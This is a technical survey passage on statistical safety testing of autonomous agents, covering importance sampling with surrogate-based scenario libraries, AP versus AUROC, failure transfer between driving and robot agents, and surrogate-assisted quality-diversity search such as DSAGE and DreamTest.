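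Failures missing from the library add a lot of variance to the estimate because the tester almost never draws them. Random testing draws one of the two about once in 500 tests, and library testing about once in 4,950. When one is drawn, it has a weight of 9.9 in the estimate, compared with 0.011 for a failure in the library. In Feng and colleagues' approximation of the variance, each scenario contributes in proportion to the square of its gap, divided by the probability of drawing it. With these numbers, an underweight scenario contributes about 900 times as much as an overweight one.

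More exploration would reduce the number of tests needed with the same faulty library, to about 3,900 with ε at 0.5 and about 2,600 with ε at 0.83, the best value. But to know that so much exploration was needed, a tester would already have to know that the library was missing failures.

In the cut-in studies, a gap between the surrogate and a simulated car also meant that more tests were needed. In 2020, Feng and colleagues chose a car-following formula, the full velocity difference model, as a surrogate that would differ noticeably from the car under test. The surrogate's library contained 342 of the 3,420 cut-ins. With this library, they needed 2,090 tests to reach a relative half-width of 0.2, compared with 190,000 for random testing. After correcting the library using 100 tests of the car, they needed only 21 more.

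The choice of surrogate agent explains much of why so many tests were needed. With the intelligent driver model as the surrogate, the earlier study needed 51 tests of the same car to reach a half-width of 0.3, equivalent to about 115 tests for a half-width of 0.2. Both surrogates are standard formulas for how people follow the car in front, and it would be hard to guess beforehand that one would require about 18 times as many tests as the other. The comparison is approximate because the two studies also used slightly different amounts of exploration.

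#### An estimate that looks precise

The true failures are known in these examples, so one can calculate how many tests a library needs. A real tester has to judge this from the test results, which can be misleading.

Suppose the tester runs 100 tests with the library that is missing two failures. There is a 98% chance that neither missing failure occurs. In that case, about 72 of the tests end in failure, all with the same small weight, and the estimate is about 0.008. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.009, which excludes the true value of 0.01. A tester who stopped at a relative half-width of 0.2 would have finished after about 38 tests, and the library would have appeared very efficient.

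In the other 2% of cases, the tester draws a missing failure. A single one raises the estimate from 0.008 to about 0.107, more than ten times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, because occasional large overestimates balance the many slight underestimates, but hardly any set of 100 tests gives a result close to 0.01.

Statisticians have studied this problem in importance sampling generally. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) analyses a case with two separate failure regions and a sampling rule designed for only one of them. The results look the same as they would if the other region didn't exist, so the estimate is too low and the error can't be detected from the data. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) notes that many failures with moderate weights can make the measured variance look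 reliable even when the estimate is far too low.

A small measured variance doesn't show that an importance sampling estimate is accurate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a tester who stops once the measured variance is small enough will very likely stop within a number of tests that depends only on the precision they asked for, even if the problem needs vastly more. The variance is measured from the same samples as the estimate, so if those samples contain no trace of a failure region, neither figure can reflect it.

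### What a high average precision can hide

The faulty library in the example would score very well on AP. Suppose the predictor ranks the eight failures in the library first, then the two harmless scenarios, and puts the two missing failures at the bottom. Its AP is 0.80, compared with 0.01 for a random ranking and 0.668 for the best predictor in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Yet the library needs twice as many tests as random testing. For a tester who only wants to find failures, the same ranking is excellent, because each of the first eight tests finds one.

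AP is so high because it depends mostly on the top of the ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain this by comparing it with another common measure, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen success, so random ranking scores 0.5 whatever the failure rate. With m as the failure rate, the two measures are

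$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E[A], \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - (1-m)\,E\!\left[\frac{A}{B}\right]$$

For each failure, A is the share of successes ranked above it, and B is the share of all scenarios ranked above it. Both are averaged over the failures.

Suppose an improved predictor moves the two missing failures from the bottom of the list to the middle. For these failures, A and B both fall from about 1 to about a half, so A/B hardly changes. AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but AP rises only from 0.802 to 0.804. A tester comparing predictors by AP would see almost no benefit, even though those two failures cause nearly all the extra tests.

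McDermott and colleagues therefore reject the widespread claim that AP is always the better measure when one class is rare. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on how the predictor will be used, and that when missing a positive case is especially serious, the measure should give more weight to mistakes at low scores. They also show that improving AP can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. They were concerned with fairness between groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of scenarios. If a car fails much more often at merging ramps than on straight roads, a developer can raise AP by improving the ranking of ramp scenarios, while the predictor remains poor at finding failures on straight roads.

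AUROC can look good even when most flagged scenarios are harmless. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, gives a simulated example with rare positive cases in which AUROC is 0.95 but AP is only 0.32. Neither measure accounts for the size of the scores. A predictor that gives every scenario a tenth of its true failure probability ranks the scenarios perfectly, despite a large gap for the more dangerous ones.

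#### Different failure rates

AP depends on the failure rate of the test set, so *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, warns against comparing AP between data sets. The study uses AP to choose between models and also reports AUROC.

A lower AP on a better agent doesn't show that the predictor has become worse at ranking, because AP also depends on the failure rate. In *DreamTest*'s parking results, the neural classifier's AP fell from 0.074 to 0.061 when results from the finished agent replaced the recorded labels. But the failure rate also fell, from 2.6% to 1.4%, so AP rose from about 3 times to about 4 times that of random ranking. AUROC rose too, from 0.648 to 0.684, although both changes are small compared with the variation between data splits.

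#### The number of labelled failures

Measuring AP for the agent under test also takes many runs of that agent. *Resolving power* (2023) cautions that a measured precision-recall curve is imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare. The simulated car in the cut-in study fails about 5 times in 10,000 tests, so a set of 100 random tests would probably contain no failures, and AP would be undefined. Collecting 100 failures would take about 200,000 runs, slightly more than random testing needed to estimate the car's failure rate directly. A tester who can do that many runs no longer needs the surrogate for that estimate. The measurement is mainly useful to researchers who want to know whether a method is likely to work on other agents.

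Labeling only the scenarios that the predictor scores highly would take fewer runs, but the resulting AP would measure how well the predictor ranks those scenarios among themselves and would not reflect failures among scenarios with low scores.

### Why recall requires random tests

To measure precision, the tester only has to run a sample of the flagged scenarios and count the failures. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on how many of the scenarios the predictor didn't flag are failures.

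The only direct way to find out is to run some of those scenarios. If the agent passes all k scenarios drawn at random at their natural rates, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below about 3/k. Suppose a car fails in 5 of every 10,000 cut-ins, and the tester wants to show that a library covers at least 80% of those failures. Failures outside the library must then occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cut-ins, and confirming that takes about 30,000 random tests with no failures. For a car that fails once in a million cut-ins, it takes about 15 million tests. Confirming recall this way requires fewer tests than measuring the failure rate by random testing, but both numbers grow at the same rate as failures become rarer.

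A clever search can't generally replace these tests. Feng and colleagues point out that if the tester has no information about where the underweight scenarios are, no search method is better than random sampling. A tester who has some information can use it, for instance by trying scenarios that scored just below the cut-off. This finds failures that resemble the predicted ones, but not those in a region that the surrogate scores as entirely safe.

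The random tests built into most sampling rules serve the same purpose, but there may be too few of them. Yang and colleagues draw a fraction ε of their tests from the natural distribution and state that this guarantees full coverage of the failures, but the guarantee assumes an unlimited number of tests. Suppose the predictor misses a group of failures that together make up one scenario in 100,000. With ε at 0.05, an average of one test in 2 million would fall in that group. Their experiments stopped after 150,000 tests, and a run of that length would have a 93% chance of never encountering the group.

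## Why a surrogate trained on one agent misjudges another

Every agent fails in some scenarios and handles the rest, and a boundary separates the two groups. A surrogate misjudges the agent under test in the scenarios that lie between their two boundaries. A cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the agent's lane, has only two parameters, so both boundaries can be drawn on a two-dimensional plot.

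### Two cars in the cut-in plane

Suppose a car cuts in and then holds its speed, while the automated car behind closes the gap at v metres per second. The automated car does nothing for a reaction time τ and then brakes at a constant rate a. The gap shrinks by vτ before the braking starts and by v²/(2a) during it. Under the one-metre accident rule of Feng and colleagues, the car has an accident if the gap at the cut-in is smaller than

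$$R_{\text{crit}} = 1 + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In this example, the surrogate reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², while the real car reacts after 1.25 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². The sketch shows the outcome at five closing speeds, with one character for each metre of gap.

```
gap (m)  0         10        20        30        40        50        60
 4 m/s   #####UU..........................................................
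 8 m/s   #############UU..................................................
12 m/s   #########################........................................
16 m/s   #####################################OOOO........................
20 m/s   ###################################################OOOOOOOOOO....
```

# both crash   U only the real car crashes   O only the surrogate crashes   . neither
```

Reaction time matters most at low closing speeds, so the real car crashes in some cut-ins that the surrogate survives, and those cut-ins are underweight (U). At high closing speeds the brakes matter more, so the overweight cut-ins (O) are ones where the surrogate crashes and the real car does not.

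The O region covers a larger area, but the U region may well matter more. A closing speed of 20 m/s is at the extreme of the Michigan data, whereas in a typical cut-in the cars travel at the same speed. The real car could therefore have more accidents in a two-metre-wide strip at low closing speeds than there are false alarms in the whole O region.

Each car in the sketch always responds the same way to a given cut-in, so the surrogate-to-real gap is +1 in the U region, −1 in the O region and zero everywhere else.

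### Different policies

The cars in the sketch differ in two numbers. Real driving programs also differ in how they choose what to do. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that the most frequent failures of the autopilots it examined occurred when they switched from a cautious policy to one of making progress, as when a car stops waiting at a junction and pulls out. If one autopilot pulls out when the nearest car is 60 metres away and another waits for a gap of 80 metres, their borderline cases will differ.

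The same study also found failures in test cases that were not among the most critical. Knowing roughly where a boundary lies and trying scenarios on both sides of it doesn't help with these. All four autopilots with AI components had such "irrational" failures in one or two types of scenario, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3%. The study describes them as worse than borderline failures because they can happen in completely unexpected situations. A surrogate based on distances and braking would rate these cases as fairly safe, even if it closely resembled the autopilot in ordinary driving.

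Policies also differ in more than overall quality. In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained four simulated drivers, each with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. All four received the same inputs and learned in ordinary traffic. The researchers then scored them in eight types of dangerous scenario, using a weighted sum of ten measures ranging from collisions to smoothness. The driver trained with PPO had the highest score in six types and the lowest in the other two, lane changes and passing another vehicle.

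The SafeBench scores are some evidence against the simplified case of Uesato and colleagues, in which an agent's failure probability is the scenario's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. Under this formula, the weakest agent would be the weakest in every scenario. The scores don't refute the formula outright, because they measure more than failures, but they suggest that it fits successive versions of one agent better than agents that learned in different ways.

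### Too few failures to locate the boundary

The predictor has to infer the boundary from the surrogate agent's record, most of which is little help. In the sketch, a crash at a gap of 2 metres and a closing speed of 16 m/s shows only that the boundary at that speed is above 2 metres. Runs close to the boundary are more informative, but when failures are rare, a record sampled at natural rates contains few of them.

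More parameters make this worse. In the two-dimensional cut-in plane, dividing 300 failures among ten bands of closing speed leaves about 30 per band, enough to place the boundary roughly. With the walking robot's ten parameters, splitting each range in half creates 1,024 cells, so 300 failures would leave at least 724 empty. The network has to extrapolate the boundary there from what it learned elsewhere. Where its estimate is too low, it produces underweight scenarios. Class balancing adds overweight ones, because it gives a score of 0.5 to scenarios of only average risk.

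Choosing a stronger surrogate agent doesn't avoid the problem. An agent nearly as good as the real one is likely to have a more similar boundary, but it may fail too rarely for the predictor to find that boundary.

### What the parameters leave out

The range and range rate of a cut-in leave out the car's own speed, the curve of the road, the light and much else. If z stands for everything omitted, the failure probability in scenario x is an average over z:

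$$P(F \mid x) = \sum_z P(F \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose one car fails a certain cut-in only in low sun, another fails it only on a bend, and each condition holds one time in ten. Both cars have a failure probability of 10%, so the measured gap between them is zero even though they fail in different circumstances. A third car that copes with both conditions has a failure probability of zero, so the gap between it and either of the others is 10 percentage points. A tester who records only range and range rate can't explain that gap, however much data they collect, because the first two cars' failures look random without data on the sun and the road.

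*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes autopilots that passed a test but failed a second version in which testers had rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map without changing their relative distances or speeds. A surrogate that receives only distances and speeds can't tell the two tests apart.

Sensors are another source of differences that a scenario's parameters may not capture. Xu and colleagues also tested programs that label the points in a laser scan as car, road and so on, with vehicles positioned to confuse them. The overlap between a program's labels and the correct ones fell from 0.81 to 0.40 for one program, but only from 0.96 to 0.88 for another. Two cars with identical driving rules could respond very differently to the same scene if each used a different one of these programs.

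### What a stronger agent inherits

It helps to have a number for how much two agents' failures overlap. The *transfer rate* from agent A to agent B is the share of A's failures in which B also fails:

$$T(A \to B) = P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails})$$

If A is the surrogate agent, 1 − T(A→B) is the share of its failures that are overweight for B. The share of B's failures that A's record misses, and that are therefore underweight, is 1 − T(B→A). The two rates are linked, because both count the scenarios in which both agents fail. With m_A and m_B as the agents' failure rates,

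$$T(A \to B)\,m_A = T(B \to A)\,m_B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T(A \to B) \le \frac{m_B}{m_A}$$

An agent that fails a hundredth as often as its predecessor can repeat at most 1% of the predecessor's failures, so a weak surrogate agent always produces mostly overweight scenarios. This does limited harm if the weak agent also fails in nearly all the scenarios where the strong agent fails, so that T(B→A) is close to 1. The training method of Uesato and colleagues depends on something like this condition. They expect a predictor trained on weaker agents to overestimate failure probabilities, which is safer than underestimating them.

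In their replay results for the median humanoid, a pose that had made an earlier version fall was only about 11 times as likely as a random pose to make the finished agent fall. Yet the predictor, trained on the same record, found falls thousands of times faster than random testing. The general pattern of what makes a pose difficult carried over, even though few individual failures did. One likely reason is that many of the old falls came from chance or from clumsiness that later training removed, and the predictor averages over such accidents.

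### One agent's own history

*DreamTest* reran the finished agent in scenarios from its own training, which allows a more direct check. Between 2% and 10% of the outcomes changed.

The following transfer rates are calculated from the counts of changed labels and the rounded failure rates.

| Task | Recorded failures that fail again | Current failures that were already in the record | Current failure rate |
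| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 40% | 70% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 43% | 6.6% |
| Driving | 62% | 56% | 12.8% |

Even an agent's own past behavior is an imperfect surrogate for the finished agent. The finished agent is much more likely to fail in a scenario with a recorded failure than in a random one. In parking, it fails again in 40% of these scenarios, nearly 30 times the overall failure rate. But a library made up only of recorded failures would miss between 30% and 57% of the scenarios in which the finished agent failed.

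Some of the outcomes changed by chance, and the direction of the changes helps to separate chance from learning. If the agent had stayed the same, a change from failure to pass would be exactly as likely as one from pass to failure. Chance would then produce a split as lopsided as the one in parking less than once in a million times, but it could easily produce the humanoid's nearly even split. In driving, more scenarios changed from pass to failure than from failure to pass, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce, so the finished agent did slightly worse than its record.

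This test detects only a net change, so an agent that had learned to handle 200 scenarios and forgotten how to handle 200 others would pass. The shift in parking may also have a simpler cause than better driving. Agents take random actions during training to explore, and those actions may have caused some of the recorded failures.

Out-of-date labels also affect how researchers judge predictors. *DreamTest* reports that earlier evaluations treated the recorded outcomes as the truth, so a predictor got credit for matching an agent that no longer existed. The effect was small here, because on each task the same one of the five older models ranked first with either set of labels.

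The overlap between versions is still large enough to be useful. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) starts the search for each new version's failures with knowledge gained from searching previous versions. On four grid-world and simulated driving tasks, this showed the potential to make the search significantly more efficient.

### Is architecture the cause?

Yang and colleagues write that scenario libraries often fail to generalise to agents whose "architectures, algorithms, or behavioral characteristics" differ from the surrogate's. Behavioural differences almost certainly matter, since a failure is a kind of behaviour. It is harder to establish whether the architecture or the learning algorithm matters in itself, and their experiments don't settle this.

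A surrogate agent can evidently be a poor match for the real agent even when both run the same algorithm. The largest loss of average precision was in the landmark game, where the surrogates were other versions of the agents under test. The walker was the only task whose surrogate agents ran different algorithms, so it should have had the largest loss if a change of algorithm were the main source of the gap.

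This doesn't rule out architecture as a cause either. The tasks differ in their parameters and failure rates, and even the walker's own predictor was weak, so its precision had less room to fall. A "different version" may have had a little more training or a great deal more. Changing the algorithm also doesn't necessarily change the architecture, since two algorithms can train networks of the same shape.

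A proper test would train many agents on the same task. Some would differ only in the random seed used in training, and others would also differ in architecture. If transfer rates were no lower between architectures than within one, architecture would not be the cause.

Comparisons of driving programs suggest that there is no simple reason why a surrogate trained on one agent misjudges another. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) ran eight planners, the part of a driving program that decides where to go, on the same scenarios in the CARLA simulator. When the car had to leave a parking space, four planners scored 100, one scored 88.5 and three scored below 2. The four with perfect scores had very different designs, including one that follows hand-written rules, one that learned by reinforcement and one that learned by imitation. The three with the lowest scores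 were less alike in another scenario, where the car lost control on the road. One scored 56 and the other two scored 100.

### Running one agent's failures on another

The parking exit shows how an agent can perform well and still be a poor surrogate. A tester who used the rule-based planner to predict failures of any of the three weak planners would conclude that leaving a parking space is safe, and would give that scenario type too little weight. According to the benchmark, similar scores can also come from different failure mechanisms. This doesn't affect the failure rate, but a developer who assumes that two planners crash for the same reason may fix the wrong fault.

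SafeBench looks for scenarios that are dangerous for several agents. Xu and colleagues produced 3,140 scenarios with four generators, some of which needed a surrogate driver to search against. They ran every scenario on four simulated drivers and kept the 2,352 (75%) that made at least two of them crash. The share kept ranged from 60.1% to 85.5% depending on the generator, and they treat this share as a measure of transferability.

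A scenario that crashes exactly two of the four drivers counts as a full success, although each driver's crash recurs in only one of the other three, so this measure isn't a transfer rate between pairs of agents. The drivers also had the same four inputs: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning and a signal for a vehicle in front. Some of their shared crashes may have happened because these inputs may not reveal a danger approaching from the side.

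Even after this selection, the drivers' crash rates differed a good deal. One driver crashed in 83% of the scenarios that were kept, and the PPO driver in 60%. For someone testing the PPO driver, the two fifths of the library that didn't make it crash would be excess, even though its own crashes had been used to help select the scenarios.

SafeBench also contains a clear case of underweight scenarios. One generator built lane-change scenarios from rules. The surrogate driver crashed in only 32% of them, but each scenario made at least two of the four tested drivers crash. A library restricted to the surrogate's crashes would have left out the other 68%.

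More recent planners differ just as much. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) alters driving scenes so that another vehicle attacks the car under test, then tests several planners on them. In one set, where the attacking vehicle brakes, a learned planner called Flow Planner failed in 58% of the scenes, up from 9% in the original scenes. Another learned planner, Diffusion Planner, failed in 15%, up from 2%. By the inequality above, at most 15/58, or 26%, of Flow Planner's failures can recur in Diffusion Planner. The true transfer rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit, and finding it requires both planners' outcomes for each scene.

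Another set of scenes started from Diffusion Planner's own driving plans. A simpler reactive planner failed in 8% of the 99 scenes it was run on, compared with 1% before the attack was added. So an attack designed around one planner made another fail more often, though the second still handled most of the scenes.

In seven of its eight failures, the reactive planner was at fault for the crash and could have prevented it by braking. Any transfer test needs this check, because a crash that no driver could avoid transfers to every agent. Keeping only the scenarios that crash several drivers, as SafeBench did, makes unavoidable crashes more likely to end up in the library.

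All of these transfer results come from simulated driving, where agents share the same roads and laws of motion. They provide no evidence on how often two agents built on language models fail at the same task. Measuring that would require running both agents several times on the same tasks, since their results vary from run to run.

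## Predicting the course of an episode as well as its outcome

Most of the failure predictors described so far compute a failure score directly from a scenario's parameters, without using data on what the agent does during the episode. This wastes data, because a training log with only a hundred failures may also record what the agent did at every step of thousands of runs. A surrogate that predicts the agent's behaviour first and then the outcome can learn from the successful runs as well.

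### Predicting where an agent will go

DSAGE, an algorithm from 2022, does this for agents that move around a grid. In one of its two test tasks, a trained agent must get through a maze. The surrogate consists of two neural networks. The first takes a picture of the maze and predicts an *occupancy grid*, the expected number of times the agent will visit each tile. The second uses the maze and the predicted grid to predict the result, including the length of the agent's path. If the agent gets stuck behind a wall, the grid should have high counts on a few tiles and none at the goal.

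The grid leaves out the order of the visits. This avoids a weakness of step-by-step prediction, where an error at one step carries over into the next, but some behaviour depends on order. In DSAGE's other task, a Mario platform game, the surrogate predicts how often the agent jumps, among other things. Adding the occupancy grid didn't improve that prediction.

#### The archive

DSAGE uses its surrogate for a *quality-diversity* search. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) defines this as a search for a collection of good solutions that differ in chosen ways, instead of a single best one. The tester chooses a few *measures*, the features in which the scenarios should differ, and divides their ranges into cells. These cells form a table called the *archive*, and each holds the best scenario found for it so far. For the maze, the measures are the number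 of wall tiles and the length of the agent's path, which counts as 648 if the agent never reaches the goal.

An *objective* is the score used to choose the best scenario. In the maze task it is 1 if the maze has a solution and 0 if not, which keeps impossible mazes from taking up cells. A tester looking for failures might instead use the time the agent takes. The *QD-score* is the sum of the objective over all cells, with empty cells counting as zero. If an archive has three filled cells with values of 10, 40 and 70, its QD-score is 120. Replacing the scenario worth 40 with one worth 60 adds 20 points, and filling an empty cell with a scenario worth 30 adds 30.

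INDAGO-NEXUS treats variety and failure score as competing objectives. An archive instead compares each scenario only with others in the same cell, so a mild but unusual failure stays in the archive no matter how many severe failures the search finds in other cells.

The simplest search of this kind, MAP-Elites, takes a scenario from the archive, changes it slightly, runs it, and stores the new version if its cell is empty or holds a worse scenario. CMA-MAE, a newer search, draws scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps moving that distribution to raise the QD-score, as *QD-MAPPER* (2024) explains. Both have to run the agent in every scenario they try. DSAGE instead searches using the surrogate's predictions and fills a provisional archive. It then runs the agent in a selection of those scenarios, adds the true results to the real archive, retrains the surrogate on them, and repeats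 the process.

After 100,000 runs in the maze task, DSAGE had a QD-score of 16,447, compared with 10,481 for MAP-Elites. DSAGE had passed 10,481 after about 34,000 runs. In the Mario task, it scored 4,362 after 10,000 runs, compared with 1,840 for a search without a surrogate.

Predicting the agent's movements accounted for only part of this gain. Without the occupancy grid, DSAGE scored 14,205 in the maze and 4,067 in Mario, so the grid added 16% and 7% respectively. The grid is especially helpful in the maze because the length of a path is proportional to the sum of the visits. In Mario, it mattered more that DSAGE ran the agent in only a small selection of scenarios per round, which left enough runs for many rounds of retraining. When DSAGE ran the agent in every scenario in the provisional archive, its Mario score fell to 2,045.

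### A robot working with a person

*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) extends DSAGE to a robot arm that shares a task with a simulated person. In one task, the person steers the arm with a joystick towards one of two objects, while the robot guesses which one and helps. In the other, the person labels three packages while the robot stamps them. They can't work on the same package at once, so the robot has to guess which package the person is heading for and go to a different one. For the package task, the surrogate predicts two occupancy grids, one for the person and one for the robot. The objective in both tasks is the time taken, so a high QD-score means that the search found many different scenarios in which the task takes a long time.

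The table shows the QD-scores after 10,000 simulated runs. The package task appears twice because the researchers tried two pairs of measures. The first pair is the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong guess. The second is the length of the robot's path and the time spent waiting. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Search | Joystick | Packages, first pair | Packages, second pair |
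| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate, using its gradient | 21,400 | 106,900 | 19,300 |
| Surrogate, without gradient | 21,000 | 113,000 | 18,700 |
| CMA-MAE | 18,000 | 87,400 | 15,600 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,800 | 67,700 | 18,400 |
| Random scenarios | 9,600 | 62,400 | 13,900 |

With the second pair of measures, the surrogate had no significant advantage over MAP-Elites. Moving the packages slightly changes the length of the robot's path, so a simple search finds plenty of variety without a surrogate.

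The advantage over CMA-MAE also disappeared when the researchers let the search vary the simulated person's speed and rationality. The better surrogate version scored 120,800 and CMA-MAE 120,700. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that these two parameters affect the person's movements much more than the position of a package does, which makes the outcome harder to predict. If so, a surrogate that predicts well for new layouts may still predict poorly for new behaviour, which is what a tester faces when the agent changes.

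The surrogate's predictions were imprecise even where it helped. Only 2% to 4% of scenarios belonged in the cell that the surrogate predicted, and the average miss was between 6 and 11 cells. The archive still filled up because scenarios that the surrogate predicted would differ usually did.

The search also exploited the surrogate's errors. Some arrangements of packages are impossible, such as those with a package off the table, so a repair program moves the packages to the nearest valid positions before simulation. The surrogate had no such limits and could predict very long completion times for impossible arrangements. Bhatt and colleagues therefore penalized scenarios according to how much repair they needed. When they removed the penalty, the search drifted so far into impossible arrangements that numerical errors stopped every surrogate run before it finished.

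Searching with a surrogate saved computing time only in the package task, where one simulated run takes a couple of minutes. In the joystick task, where a run takes a few seconds, training and searching the surrogate took longer than the simulated runs it replaced.

To check that the failures weren't artefacts of the simulator, the researchers recreated four scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one of them, the robot set off for a package because the person seemed more likely to want one of the other two. But the person was heading for the same package, so the robot had to go all the way back to another one. The recreations show that the failures can happen with a real arm, but not how often people would move that way. The search also found faults in the simulator, such as packages that the real arm could reach and the simulated one couldn't.

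These surrogates learn from runs of the robot under test, so there is no agent mismatch. When the researchers tried a second robot program in the joystick task, they trained a new surrogate for it, and the surrogate again beat the other searches.

### Imagining a run step by step

The surrogate in *DreamTest* predicts a run step by step, whereas an occupancy grid summarises the whole run at once. This surrogate is a *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation changes when the agent takes a given action. Researchers have mostly used world models to train agents on experience the models generate, but *DreamTest* uses one to predict how a test would unfold and whether it would end badly.

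The model describes the situation at step t with two sets of numbers. The memory, h_t, summarises what has happened so far, and z_t is a random part that covers what the memory leaves open. An imagined run then goes as follows:

1. A network converts the scenario x into an initial memory h₀, and the model draws z₀ from a distribution that depends on h₀.
2. The *action head*, one of the network's outputs, predicts the action that the agent would take next.
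3. The model updates the memory and draws a new random part.
4. The *termination head* gives the probability that the run ends at this step, and the *failure head* gives a score for how likely the run is to be a failure if it does.

The model repeats the last three steps until the run is almost certain to have ended or reaches a time limit. In symbols, the update is

$$h_t = \text{GRU}(h_{t-1},\, z_{t-1},\, \hat a_t,\, e_x), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

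Here â_t is the predicted action, e_x is an encoded version of the scenario, and GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a standard network for updating a memory. The encoded scenario is an input at every step so that, for instance, the shape of a bend is still available when the imagined car reaches it.

The model learns all of this from the log of the agent's training. During learning, it receives the real observation at each step and predicts what comes next. In use, it has no real run to follow and must build on its own predictions, so it is also trained to predict one or more steps ahead without new observations. The failure head learns only from the last step of each run, because a parking run that ended in a crash may have been going well ten steps earlier, and labelling that earlier step a failure would be misleading.

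#### Working out the score

Let d_t be the termination probability at step t and y_t the failure score. The probability that the run is still going after step t is

$$S_t = (1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_t)$$

with S₀ = 1. The chance that it ends at exactly step t is S_{t−1}d_t, and the score for one imagined run is

$$s = \sum_t S_{t-1}\,d_t\,y_t$$

Here is an invented run in which a car reverses past a parked car and has a time limit of three steps.

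| Step | Termination probability d | Still going before the step | Chance of ending here | Failure score y | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 + 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.135 |

The car is closest to the parked car at step 2, and that step contributes most of the score. The chance that the run ends at step 3 is 0.45 × 0.80, or 0.36. The remaining 0.09 is the chance that the run would have continued, and the model adds it to the last step so that the chances sum to 1. This run's total score is 0.56. Because z is random, other imagined runs of the same scenario turn out differently. If two more runs scored 0.40 and 0.30, the scenario's score would be the average of the three, 0.42.

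Simpler rules would give this run quite different scores. Using the highest failure score gives 0.90, using the last gives 0.30, and using the plain average gives 0.47. Weighting by the chance of ending makes sense because the failure head has learned to score only final moments, so its output in the middle of a run means little unless the run might end there.

### How well it ranks failures

The experiments compare the world model with the five older types of predictor on INDAGO's parking, humanoid and driving tasks, over ten splits of each log. *DreamTest* calls the driving task DonkeyCar, after its simulator. The table gives the mean AP against both the outcomes recorded in the log and new outcomes from rerunning the finished agent.

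| Task | World model, recorded | Best older model, recorded | World model, rerun | Best older model, rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Humanoid | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| Driving | 0.393 | 0.263 | 0.422 | 0.304 |

The world model's lead is statistically significant in parking and driving. On the humanoid, its lead over the polynomial model is small enough to be due to chance. The world model is still far from perfect. On the recorded outcomes, its AP is about six times that of a random ranking in parking and about three times on the humanoid.

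*DreamTest* also tests five sets of scenarios that differ from most of the training data. Because AP depends on the failure rate, the last column adds the world model's AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Shifted test set | World model, AP | Best older model, AP | World model, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking: target spaces absent from training | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.63 |
| Parking: starting positions beyond the training range | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.81 |
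| Humanoid: most unusual 20% of torso heights | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
| Humanoid: most unusual 5% of torso heights | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.77 |
| Driving: most winding 20% of tracks | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.75 |

The world model has the highest mean AP on all five sets, though its lead over the second-best method isn't significant for the new parking spaces or the most extreme torso heights. On ordinary scenarios, rerun with the finished agent, its AUROC is between 0.80 and 0.83. Compared with that, its AUROC barely drops on new starting positions, drops a little on unusual postures and drops more on winding tracks. On parking spaces it has never encountered as targets, it loses most of its advantage over random ranking. The last three sets are also fairly mild tests, because they consist of the extremes of what a random generator normally produces.

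### Counting only new failures

*DreamTest* tests whether better ranking helps find more failures by giving every method 50 simulator runs and repeating the experiment ten times. Each type of surrogate guides the same search algorithms that INDAGO uses. Each score is the average output of ten separately trained models of the same type, which is steadier than the output of any single model.

Only new failures count. A failure is a repeat if all its parameters match those of a failure in the training log after rounding to four decimal places. Without this rule, a search could score well by returning the logged failures it started from.

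| Task | World model | Best older model | Random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 (neural classifier, genetic algorithm) | under 1 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 (neural classifier, hill climbing) | at most 4 |
| Driving | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 (radial basis functions, ranking) | under 1 |

The differences in parking and driving are statistically significant, but the difference on the humanoid isn't (p = 0.10). Each figure is for the search algorithm that worked best with that type of model, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which one that was. In parking with the world model, ranking found 6.6 failures, less than half as many as hill climbing. In driving it was the other way round, and hill climbing found 4.7.

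In driving, the finished agent failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks. At that rate, 50 random tests would produce about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one. The logged tracks were evidently harder than those the generator usually produces, so AP on the log is only a rough guide to how well a model ranks a fresh pool.

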